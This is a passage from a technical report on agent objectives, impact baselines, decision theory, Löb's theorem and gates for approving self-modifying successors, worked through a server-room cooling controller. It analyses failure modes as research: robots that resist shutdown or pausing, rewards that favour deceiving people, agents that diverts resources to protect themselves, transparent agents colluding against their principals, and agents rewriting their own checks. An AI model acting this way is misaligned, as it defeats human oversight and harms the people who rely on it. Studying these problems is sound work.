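where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much it cares about itself and others, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. Before it finishes, it receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. In a variant for agents that act at the same time, it receives a share of the others' rewards as they arrive.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this variant in a simulated workshop with one key. Two agents each needed the key to build a box, and the second agent lost 100 points if it never got the key. With $\alpha_1$ set to 1, the first agent's behaviour depended on $\alpha_2$ as follows.

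| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so even slight concern for the second agent, a weight just above 1/90, makes returning it worthwhile.

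The method goes wrong when the agent's value functions for different people use different scales. In another of their examples, a garden's owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks across it. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. The owner may mind that much, or the owner's value function may just use larger numbers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also warn that their agent may avoid finishing. If the others can expect only negative rewards after it finishes, it can postpone its share of those losses by carrying on. They prove that this cannot happen if the agent gets a negative reward at every step, does not discount the future, and has a reliable way to finish.

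Empowerment avoids the need to know anybody's values. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Christoph Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should protect and increase the empowerment of people. It is the largest amount of information that a person's action $a$ can carry about the resulting state $s'$:

$$E = \max_{\pi}\; I_{\pi}(a; s')$$

The maximum is over all ways $\pi$ of choosing the action. A receptionist with four buttons that reliably do four different things has 2 bits of empowerment. If a fault makes all four do the same thing, the receptionist has 0 bits. So the measure can be used to detect a loss of control without a list of the receptionist's goals. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that Du and colleagues found in 2020 that assistants that increased an estimate of empowerment sometimes did better than ones that tried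 to infer the person's goal.

However, empowerment measures what a person could do in principle, so a menu with 1,000 options gives about 10 bits even if the receptionist can never find the right one. It also matters whose empowerment the agent increases. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that empowers its user can disempower a bystander, for example when it controls a bottleneck that both rely on. A controller that divides cold air between the clinic's servers and another company's might give the clinic all of it.

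### Human power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to fix these problems by returning to goals, without guessing which goal a person actually has. They define the power of person $h$ in state $s$ as

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V_h(s, g)$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they wanted to, given their likely mistakes and how everybody else behaves. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham usually set it to 2. A receptionist who can certainly get either of two outcomes then has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit of power. One who has a 50% chance of getting any of four outcomes has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

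The robot combines the power of everybody it affects into a reward

$$U = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}\Big)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one person can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. If one of them drops to zero, that person's term alone is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however powerful the other becomes. A controller with this reward would have a strong reason not to take all the cold air from the other company, if its designer had included that company's staff in the sum.

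In a small simulation, a locked door separated a person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about real people because the person was also a simple program.

The measure accounts for mistakes but may give them too little weight. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a fallible person, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives 19 options. The model also implies that the person would pick the right one only about 53% of the time, so a receptionist would probably prefer fewer options.

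The reward can also favour deception, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. In one of their examples, two people can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person's chance is 1/3 and the other's is 1. If both defect, each has a chance of 1/6. Each person therefore does best to cooperate if they expect the other to defect, and to defect if they expect the other to cooperate. A robot that could influence their beliefs would make each falsely expect the other to defect, so that both cooperated and had equal chances.

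Reliance causes a further problem. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from explicit axioms and ask whether a robot that used it would let people switch it off. They find that it would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but only, as an approximation, if

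$$p\,\gamma\, d < 1$$

where $p$ is the probability at each step that somebody pauses it, $\gamma$ is its discount factor, and $d$ is how many bits of power people lose while it is paused. With $\gamma$ close to 1 and a loss of 10 bits, it accepts the button if $p$ is below about 10%. With a loss of 50 bits, $p$ has to be below about 2%. The more people depend on the robot, the less willing it is to be paused.

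### When doing nothing is no longer neutral

The clinic handled 60 bookings a day by hand before it had the booking system. It now handles 100, and most of the staff who did this work by hand have left. If the controller shut down and the system stopped, the remaining staff could handle only 20. Any penalty for harming the clinic has to compare this outcome with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines whether the shutdown counts as harm.

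In 2018, Krakovna and her co-authors considered three baselines: the initial state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, and the state that would result if it did nothing now. A designer could also use the service the clinic currently gets as the baseline.

| Baseline | Bookings a day in the baseline | Loss if the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic before the system | 60 | 40 |
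| The clinic today if it had never had the system | 60, if the staff had stayed | 40 |
| Doing nothing from now on | 20 | 0 |
| Present service | 100 | 80 |

Comparing with the initial state at least identifies withdrawal as harmful. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use this baseline in one version of their reward, which replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and its initial value $V(s_0)$. The agent then gets no credit for raising bookings above 60 and no penalty for cutting them from 100 to 60, although 40 patients a day would lose a service they had come to expect.

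The comparison with a clinic that never had the system is fairer if other things have changed. If a shortage of receptionists would have reduced the clinic to 45 bookings anyway, the loss from withdrawal is 25, not 40. But somebody has to estimate what would have happened, and that estimate becomes less reliable every year.

If the baseline is doing nothing from now on, withdrawal incurs no penalty because it is the same as the baseline. The 2018 paper acknowledges this weakness. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so the penalty ignores any damage that the crash would also have caused. Following the road would be a better baseline for a car, but the paper notes that it is hard to define an equivalent for every task. The do-nothing baseline also misses delayed effects, because it restarts from the present state at every step. By the time a receptionist leaves,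 the baseline already includes the events that made the job unnecessary. An agent could therefore make the clinic dependent on it and then abandon the clinic without being penalised for either.

Using present service as the baseline has the opposite fault. It penalises the full loss of 80 bookings, but it also penalises any replacement that works less well at first, even if the clinic's managers want it. Over time this could keep the clinic on a system its managers no longer like. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, relate the main unsolved problems of such penalties to basic design decisions such as the choice of baseline.

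When the system was new, doing nothing was neutral because the staff could still do the work by hand. If the controller issued the same shutdown command now, it would have a different effect because the staff have gone. The clinic would lose 80 bookings, of which 40 are extra bookings the system made possible and 40 are bookings the clinic could once have handled without it. The clinic's managers share responsibility for the loss of the second 40, since they let the staff go.

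A measure of daily service would not have detected the loss of these staff as it happened, because the clinic still handled 100 bookings a day. To detect it, the controller's model has to include the possibility that the system fails. If the system fails one day in 50, the clinic would average $0.98 \times 100 + 0.02 \times 60 = 99.2$ bookings a day with the old staff and 98.4 without them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar precaution, in which the robot assumes that it may break down at some rate, to discourage it from making people too dependent. But the 0.8 bookings a day are small compared with the cost of several salaries, so a controller that considered only the average might still encourage the clinic to let the staff go, even though 40 more patients would go without an appointment on the day of a failure.

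A more suitable baseline might be an orderly exit, in which the controller keeps working until the clinic can handle 60 bookings by hand again. If hiring and training take 60 working days, the clinic would lose 80 bookings a day compared with this baseline if the controller stopped immediately, or 4,800 in total. It would lose none if the controller stopped after the handover. The controller would need information on how long the clinic takes to recover and whether its managers want to rehire anyone. The designer would also have to make an exception for emergencies, because otherwise the penalty would apply even when engineers needed to stop a faulty controller at once.

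## Choosing actions and approving changes to oneself

A controller that can predict its effects on the clinic still has to choose a fan speed. Its model of the room already includes a forecast of that choice, which can interfere with the choice itself. A related problem arises every month, when somebody has to decide whether the next version of the controller is fit to replace the current one.

### Predicting a choice while making it

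The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is currently choosing between, or in Levi's phrase, that "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for this concerns bets, which philosophers often use to define probabilities. By that definition, an agent thinks an event is 30% likely if it would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens.

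Suppose fast fans are worth 6 to the controller and slow fans are worth 5, and somebody offers it a ticket that pays 10 if it runs the fans slowly. If it buys the ticket at price $c$ and runs them slowly, it gets $15 - c$. If it ignores the offer, it gets 6. It should therefore pay up to 9 for the ticket, however unlikely it thought slow fans were beforehand. The price depends on how the ticket changes the controller's incentives, so it does not measure a belief. Spohn and Levi also thought an agent's probabilities for its own actions would be useless, because an agent compares options by their consequences and not by how likely it is to take them.

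Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation is compatible with self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and defended probabilities for one's own choices as rational. Even if a bet fails to measure a belief, the belief may still exist. James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, replied to Levi that these beliefs are also useful. If somebody has already predicted the controller's command with 90% accuracy, and the controller thinks it will choose "fast" with probability $p$, the chance that the prediction was "fast" is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. The controller cannot calculate this without $p$. Joyce accepted that beliefs about one's own choices are unusual because they can help make themselves true.

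The replies seem right for the agents in this report. Self-AIXI mainly needs probabilities for its later actions, which Levi's thesis allows. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict even their next action without contradiction. But certainty causes a problem for an agent that compares options by conditional probability, because it has to divide by the probability of each option. If it is sure it will not take an option, the calculation becomes $0/0$, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

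### Löb's theorem

Agents that reason by proof have a stranger problem, which comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let $PA \vdash \varphi$ mean that PA proves the sentence $\varphi$, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical sentence that expresses "a proof of $\varphi$ exists". Then

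$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi$$

Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable in PA, then $\varphi$ is true" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it already proves. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove this implication for every sentence, which would be a natural form of self-endorsement. When $\varphi$ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

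The proof starts with a self-referring sentence, which logicians build in much the same way as a program that prints its own text.

1. Let $\psi$ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, or "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$".
2. If PA proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, because it can check its own proofs. From these two it proves $\varphi$. PA can carry out this reasoning about itself, so $PA \vdash (\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
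3. By assumption, $PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi)$. Together with step 2, this gives $PA \vdash (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$.
4. That is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA proves $\psi$, and therefore $\Box\psi$. By step 3, PA proves $\varphi$.

The theorem also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences like $\psi$, because they assume that whatever an agent knows or believes is true, or at least that the agent believes it is. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

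### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show how an agent can make an obviously bad choice without any mistake in its logic. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its simple world, which pays the value of the bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

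Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the world pays $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this by reading its own code, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove $P$.

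The agent finds that proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, although $P$ is true. The agent needed to know what it would get if it took the $10, and the "if" of logic does not express that.

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length, so the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch published one in 2019, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives it from a weaker assumption about how long it takes a system to check its own proofs.

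The example depends on the agent treating the $10 as its default. An agent that searched for any proof about both bills, starting with the shortest, would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But the genuine proof gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, while the spurious one hardly does, so in a server room the agent could easily find the spurious proof first.

### What would happen otherwise

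The controller needs a way to evaluate commands it will not give. Suppose that on cool evenings slow fans would earn 10 and fast fans earn 6, but the controller runs them fast unless a processor fault, which occurs on one evening in 1,000, makes it run them slowly. Damage from the fault itself brings that evening's total to −50. The table compares four ways of valuing slow fans.

| Method | Value of slow fans | Value of fast fans |
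|---|---|---|
| Condition on the command | −50 | 6 |
| The same, with slow fans tried at random on 1% of sound evenings | 4.5 | 6 |
| The same, with 2% | 7.1 | 6 |
| Intervene on the command | 9.94 | 5.94 |

Conditioning fails because slow fans occur only together with a fault. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always turns left for a similar reason. It thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too. If the agent is slightly uncertain about its hardware, it can condition on turning right without dividing by zero, but it still has an absurd view of what would happen if it did.

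Exploration works if it is frequent enough to outweigh the faults, which here means more than about 1.4% of evenings. The agent also must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it would treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. Even then, it can learn the wrong lesson from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's character or source code. A random, one-off theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

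A causal intervention cuts the arrow from the fault to the command, so the command no longer counts as evidence about the fault. This gives a sensible answer in the example if the designer has drawn the right causal graph. It is less clear what to cut when the agent knows its own code. If the code implies "fast", setting the command to "slow" means assuming a world in which a program does not do what its code implies. The intervention also does not settle whether a copy of the agent in another room changes its command too.

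A logical counterfactual would answer that question by supposing that the program outputs "slow" wherever it runs. Nobody has a satisfactory general definition of logical counterfactuals. In ordinary logic, a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that slow fans earn nothing. Demski and Garrabrant note that the right answer looks easy to an outsider, who has already divided the problem into an agent and a world with a gap where the agent goes. The agent has to work out that division from inside.

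### Choosing alongside a copy

The treatment of copies matters most in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two identical controllers share a power supply, and each can save power or take extra. The table shows what one controller earns.

| | Other saves power | Other takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| Save power | 3 | 0 |
| Take extra | 5 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. If an exact copy always makes the same choice, saving power is news that both save, worth 3, and taking extra is news that both take extra, worth 1, so the controller saves power. If the copy is imperfect and its choice matches the controller's with probability $p$, saving is worth $3p$ and taking extra is worth $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$, so the controller saves power if $p$ is more than $5/7$, or about 71%.

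Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects. The controller's choice doesn't affect the other room, and taking extra earns more whatever happens there. If the other controller saves power with probability $q$, taking extra is worth $1 + q$ more than saving. A causal theorist objects that the evidential controller chooses actions for the good outcomes they indicate rather than the good outcomes they cause. For the same reason, it runs its fans fast on cool evenings to avoid evidence that its processor has a fault.

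That objection is convincing in the case of the fault. An evidentialist can reply that a controller with full insight into its own reasoning would already know about the fault, so it would learn nothing new from the command. But a faulty processor might prevent such insight. In the case of the copies, the evidential controllers earn 3 each while the causal ones earn 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential reasoning because similar programs tend to behave similarly, and their embedded equilibria build on this. A causal theorist can answer that some situations reward irrational choices and this is one of them. The engineers can prefer a pair of controllers that doesn't waste power without settling which theory is rational.

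Controllers that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, and let $\varphi$ be "both cooperate". If $\varphi$ is provable, each finds the proof and cooperates, so PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $\varphi$. They therefore cooperate, even if their code is formatted differently or written in different languages. Here the agents benefit from the kind of circular proof that cost the other agent $5. Two copies of Critch's bounded version also cooperate if they can search long enough proofs, though how long is enough is an open problem. Levine warns that agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.

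A causal controller would itself see a reason to rewrite its code before the engineers copied it, because doing so would cause both copies to save power, which is worth 3 to each instead of 1. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat this kind of recommendation as a sign of inconsistency, since a decision theory that advises an agent to adopt a different one fails by its own standard.

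### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when an agent would approve a successor built on the same principles as itself. They called agents that do so "tiling agents" because the design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles on a floor. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, considers agents that act only on proof.

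Suppose this month's controller carries out a plan only if it can prove in some system $T$ that the plan is safe, and next month's controller will follow the same rule. This month's controller cannot list every plan its successor might choose, so it has to reason about them in general terms.

1. The successor will carry out plan $b$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ that $b$ is safe.
2. So if it carries out $b$, then "$b$ is safe" is provable in $T$.
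3. So $b$ is safe.

The last step requires $T$ to prove "if it is provable that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe" for every plan $b$ the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proved this implication for a plan, it would also prove that the plan is safe. A system that met the requirement would therefore approve every such plan, including one to switch off all the fans for a day.

The controller could still approve a successor that used a weaker system, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one makes no mistakes. But each version would have to use a weaker system than the one before. If the first controller had twelve levels of extra strength to give up, monthly replacement would use them all within a year.

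Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed several partial solutions. In one, every version uses the same proof system, which contains an unspecified number $\kappa$ that stands for how many replacements are still to come. The system assumes that whatever it proves about $\kappa$ also holds for $\kappa - 1$, so each version can approve a successor that has one fewer replacement ahead of it. But the guarantee covers only a limited number of replacements. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes the proof-based results in general as working only when the chain of successors is finite.

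Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 why the limit is hard to remove. An agent that trusts its successors too freely can fall into the procrastination paradox. Suppose a controller must eventually order a replacement for a worn fan but has no deadline. This month's version reasons that next month's version will either order the fan or have a proof that a later version will. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that the fan will arrive anyway and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them orders the fan. A deadline solves this because the last version before it can't leave the job to a successor.

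Fallenstein and Soares later named the underlying goal Vingean reflection: trusting a more capable successor without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to planning a drive to a new city without planning every step on arrival. They note that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that aim for acceptable performance rather than the best outcome.

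Other authors weaken what the agent has to prove. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor has the agent prove only that its successor's actions will come with safety proofs, not that they will be safe. In the example above, the controller would stop at step 2, which needs no self-trust. It cannot take step 3 itself, but an engineer who trusts $T$ can do so on its behalf. Payor expects the approach to be brittle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with a weaker notion, "assertible", which a system can apply to all of its own conclusions. It also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

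### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that is 99% sure of its own reliability avoids the same contradiction. Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach for this reason.

Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, including those that nobody has had time to prove, so probabilities for mathematical statements need a separate theory. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, treats statements like shares in a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement under consideration, which serves as its probability, while a slow process reveals more theorems. Levine explains that its defining condition is that no trader using an efficient strategy can make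 unlimited profit from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

A controller that uses a market of this kind learns to trust the market's later prices. If it supposed that next year it would give some update a more than 95% chance of being safe, it would already give it about that chance or higher, even without knowing the evidence or arguments behind the later estimate. This kind of trust is close to what Vingean reflection requires, but it is guaranteed only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that the method doesn't provide a good decision rule by itself.

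Their own theorem concerns agents that use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have committed itself to before its latest observations. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, but before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Most agents would therefore want to bind themselves beforehand, but an updateless agent doesn't need to, because it pays anyway.

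Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses one response at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself, given five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the controller |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | An edit fixes its response to one other situation and cannot force further edits |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a response in advance is worth the same as giving that response anyway |
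| Faith in joint argmax | It values its later choice as highly as the best choice, before knowing what that is |
| Action coordination | The best later choice stays the best when its present choice is also the best |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | It is certain that it will follow its decision rule |

Suppose the controller could edit itself today to run the fans fast if Friday is hot. This edit would be worth 6. The best response to a hot Friday would be worth 8, but the controller has not yet worked out what that response is. If it trusts itself to choose that response later, it values not editing itself at 8 and makes no edit. If it valued its later choice at only 5, it would make the edit and lose 2 units. The same kind of self-doubt keeps the agent on its island in the "sink or swim" problem.

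Demski and colleagues admit that this faith is a strong requirement, and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They also ignore hardware as long as it runs the software faithfully, which an overheating server does not. A controller that makes errors when hot should not be certain that it will follow its rule on Friday. Fairness also fails because, as in Soares's Heating Up game, working out a response heats the processor far more than looking up a fixed one. Such a controller may be right to fix its response in advance, so the theorem does not apply to it.

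*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about faith. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most $\varepsilon$, it prefers self-modification by at most $\varepsilon$, because the rest of the proof does not enlarge the error. The paper adds conditions under which a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero. A low average error is a weak safeguard when edits are hard to undo. An agent that made a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 100 errors in its first 10,000 rounds. Its average error would still tend to zero, but the errors would never stop, and one might disable the part of the agent that learns.

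### Testing a successor from outside

In the server room, the engineers can have an automatic test decide on updates instead of the controller. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call such a test a gate. They prove that no gate can always finish with an answer and also accept every genuine improvement and nothing else.

For any such gate, somebody could write a version of Contrary that runs the gate on Contrary's own code. This version then cools badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result also covers gates that use randomness and have a bounded chance of error. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the bad update but does not make the gate correct.

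A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it must reject infinitely many good ones. Showing that an update is better may require proving that the old program would never have succeeded, however long it ran, and some true statements of this kind can't be proved in the system. The theorems don't limit a gate that uses a person's judgment, but they also don't show that people judge updates well.

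Guarantees are possible again if the gate tests a limited number of updates for a limited time. An update that started running the whole gate inside itself would run out of time and fail the test. But the guarantees then cover only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that improve this score while making the program worse. Here is their construction with six test problems.

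| Version | Problems solved within the time limit | Problems solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 3 |

Each update solves one more problem quickly but fails on another that the previous version solved slowly. A gate that checks only results within the time limit accepts all three. For the clinic, this is a more realistic danger than an update designed to contradict its gate, because it can happen without anyone intending it. A new controller could respond faster to sudden heat but cope worse with slow wear, which a one-day test would not reveal. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit. Benchmarks can also mislead about an agent's potential. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports a mismatch between how well coding agents score and how promising they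 are as a basis for further improvement.

### Changing the standard of judgement

All these gates rely on agreement about what counts as better. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, classifies updates by the deepest thing they change. At the shallowest level, the controller acts without any change to its organisation. A deeper update changes a local rule, such as the temperature at which the fans speed up, and a still deeper one changes the procedure for retuning such rules. The deepest changes the criterion for deciding which changes to keep. Koch adds that whether any of these updates is self-modification depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the engineers do all the updating and are outside that boundary, the controller is not modifying itself.

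Suppose the engineers want next month's controller to count timely bookings as well as temperature and fan power.

| | This month's controller | Next month's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and power | 80 | 76 |
| Timely bookings | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 90 | 94 |

This month's controller beats next month's 80 to 76 by the old criterion but loses 90 to 94 by the new one. Each criterion favours the controller designed for it, so neither comparison shows that the change of criterion was right. Koch argues that any definite judgement relies on some standard that stays stable during the judgement. The engineers could use one that belongs to neither controller, such as the number of patients who miss appointments. They could revise that standard later too, but they would need something else to judge the revision by.

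In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) uses algebra to make a similar argument about identity. Let $U$ be the operation that updates a system and $D$ the operation that distinguishes its parts. If $UD = DU$, distinguishing the parts before or after the update gives the same result, so the distinctions survive the update. If an update changes $D$ itself, the system may no longer have a fixed way to tell whether it is still the same system. This matters if a later version has to keep an earlier version's promises, but it matters less to the clinic, which can replace its controller with an entirely different one as long as the room stays cool.

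*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a self-describing program can rewrite every part of itself over a series of steps, including the part that does the rewriting, while keeping its description up to date. The proof uses a trivial evaluator, so it shows which programs this process can reach but doesn't show whether the changes are improvements.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) judges every successor on the same distribution of user tasks, so scores are comparable from month to month. But the controller's work can change the tasks. If better cooling attracts more bookings, a test based on last year's load will gradually become too easy.

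Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, would add a second condition to the gate, so that an update must preserve people's ability to correct the system later as well as its performance. In a small synthetic experiment, they trained a classifier past a set limit and then gave it a fixed amount of corrective training. Its original accuracy had barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.915, but its gain from the correction was 0.0044, compared with 0.0050 for a classifier that had stopped at the limit. Both gains varied by more than 0.003, so this is weak evidence that continued training made the classifier harder to correct. Their argument about the gate does not depend on the experiment. If the agent can rewrite the gate, it can remove whichever condition an update would fail.

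When the engineers compare programs for the monthly replacement, they could keep the criterion and the test problems fixed, and change the criterion only in a month when the program stays the same. Otherwise they could not tell whether a higher score came from a better controller or an easier criterion. They could store the gate where the controller has no write permission. They should run it on a different server, since heat could corrupt the gate's result as easily as it corrupts a fan command.

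## Whether modelling dependencies and dependents makes an agent protect them

A controller could have an accurate model of the server room and the clinic and still let the booking system fail. The model gives the likely results of each action, but the controller's reward determines which results it tries to bring about.

Suppose the controller can divert cold air from the rest of the room to its own server. This cuts the chance that it will lose 50 units of later reward from 5% to 1%, which is worth 2 units on average. It also raises the chance that the booking system stops for the day from 5% to 30%. Each such day costs the clinic 80 bookings, so the expected loss is another 20 bookings. If the controller's reward includes $w$ units for each booking, it diverts the air when

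$$2 > 20w$$

or in other words when $w$ is less than 0.1. A better model would give more accurate figures than 2 and 20, but it would not change $w$. A controller with $w = 0$ would divert the air even if it knew exactly which patients would miss their appointments.

The controller needs no such term to protect its own server. It has to keep running to earn later reward, so almost any goal that extends into the future gives it a reason to protect the server once it models what the server does. Modelling its dependencies better therefore often changes what an agent protects, while modelling its dependents better does so only if the agent already values them or needs them for something else.

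### Including others in the self

Some authors hope to close this gap by broadening what the agent counts as part of itself. *Cooperation Without Kindness or Strategy* considers a player in a prisoner's dilemma against its clone. Affection or a change in incentives might persuade the player to cooperate, but if it regards the clone's outcomes as its own, the two no longer have separate interests and there is no dilemma.

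In the example of the two controllers that share a power supply, each earned more for itself by taking extra power, whatever the other did. If a controller instead adds the other's earnings to its own, the total is 6 if both save power, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so saving power is better whatever the other does.

However, the controller's model still has the same actions and the same four outcomes. Only its preferences have changed, since it now adds the two earnings together. It could also regard the other controller as part of itself and give that part no weight. Agents often sacrifice parts of themselves, as a lizard does when it sheds its tail to escape. A controller that counted the whole room as part of itself could still switch off the booking system to save power.

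### Contemplative AI

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, develop the idea of a wider self into a programme for AI safety. They propose to build four principles from Buddhism into AI systems:

- mindfulness, or continuous monitoring of the system's own reasoning and subgoals
- emptiness, or treating all goals and beliefs as provisional
- non-duality, or treating the line between self and other as a useful construction instead of a basic fact
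- boundless care for the flourishing of all beings.

They argue that a system that saw itself and its surroundings as one interdependent process would be less likely to turn against people to secure its own survival. The system would still know which body and actions were its own.

Their formula for non-duality is equivalent to

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,e) - \ln p(e) - \ln p(s \mid e) - \ln p_{\gamma_e}(o \mid s,e)\big]$$

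where $s$ is the state of the agent, $e$ the state of its environment and $o$ what it observes. $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ is the average over the agent's beliefs $q(s,e)$, which it chooses to make $F$, the free energy, as small as possible. The parameter $\gamma_e$ sets how much confidence it has in the environment's contribution to its observations.

The formula can be rearranged so that $F$ equals the divergence of $q(s,e)$ from the Bayesian posterior $p(s,e \mid o)$, minus $\ln p(o)$. The last term does not depend on $q$, so $F$ is smallest when the agent's beliefs match that posterior. Suppose the room is hot 20% of the time, and a sensor reads "high" 90% of the time when it is hot and 10% of the time when it is not. The processor is faulty with probability 0.3 in a hot room and 0.05 in a normal one. After a high reading, any controller that minimises $F$ with this model, including one built to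 sabotage the clinic, assigns probability 0.69 to the room being hot and 0.22 to its processor being faulty.

The joint form does not weaken the boundary between self and other either. Every joint distribution over $s$ and $e$ can take the form $p(s \mid e)\,p(e)$, even if the agent and its environment are independent. The formula also has separate variables for the two, and $\gamma_e$ does not measure how sharply the agent distinguishes them.

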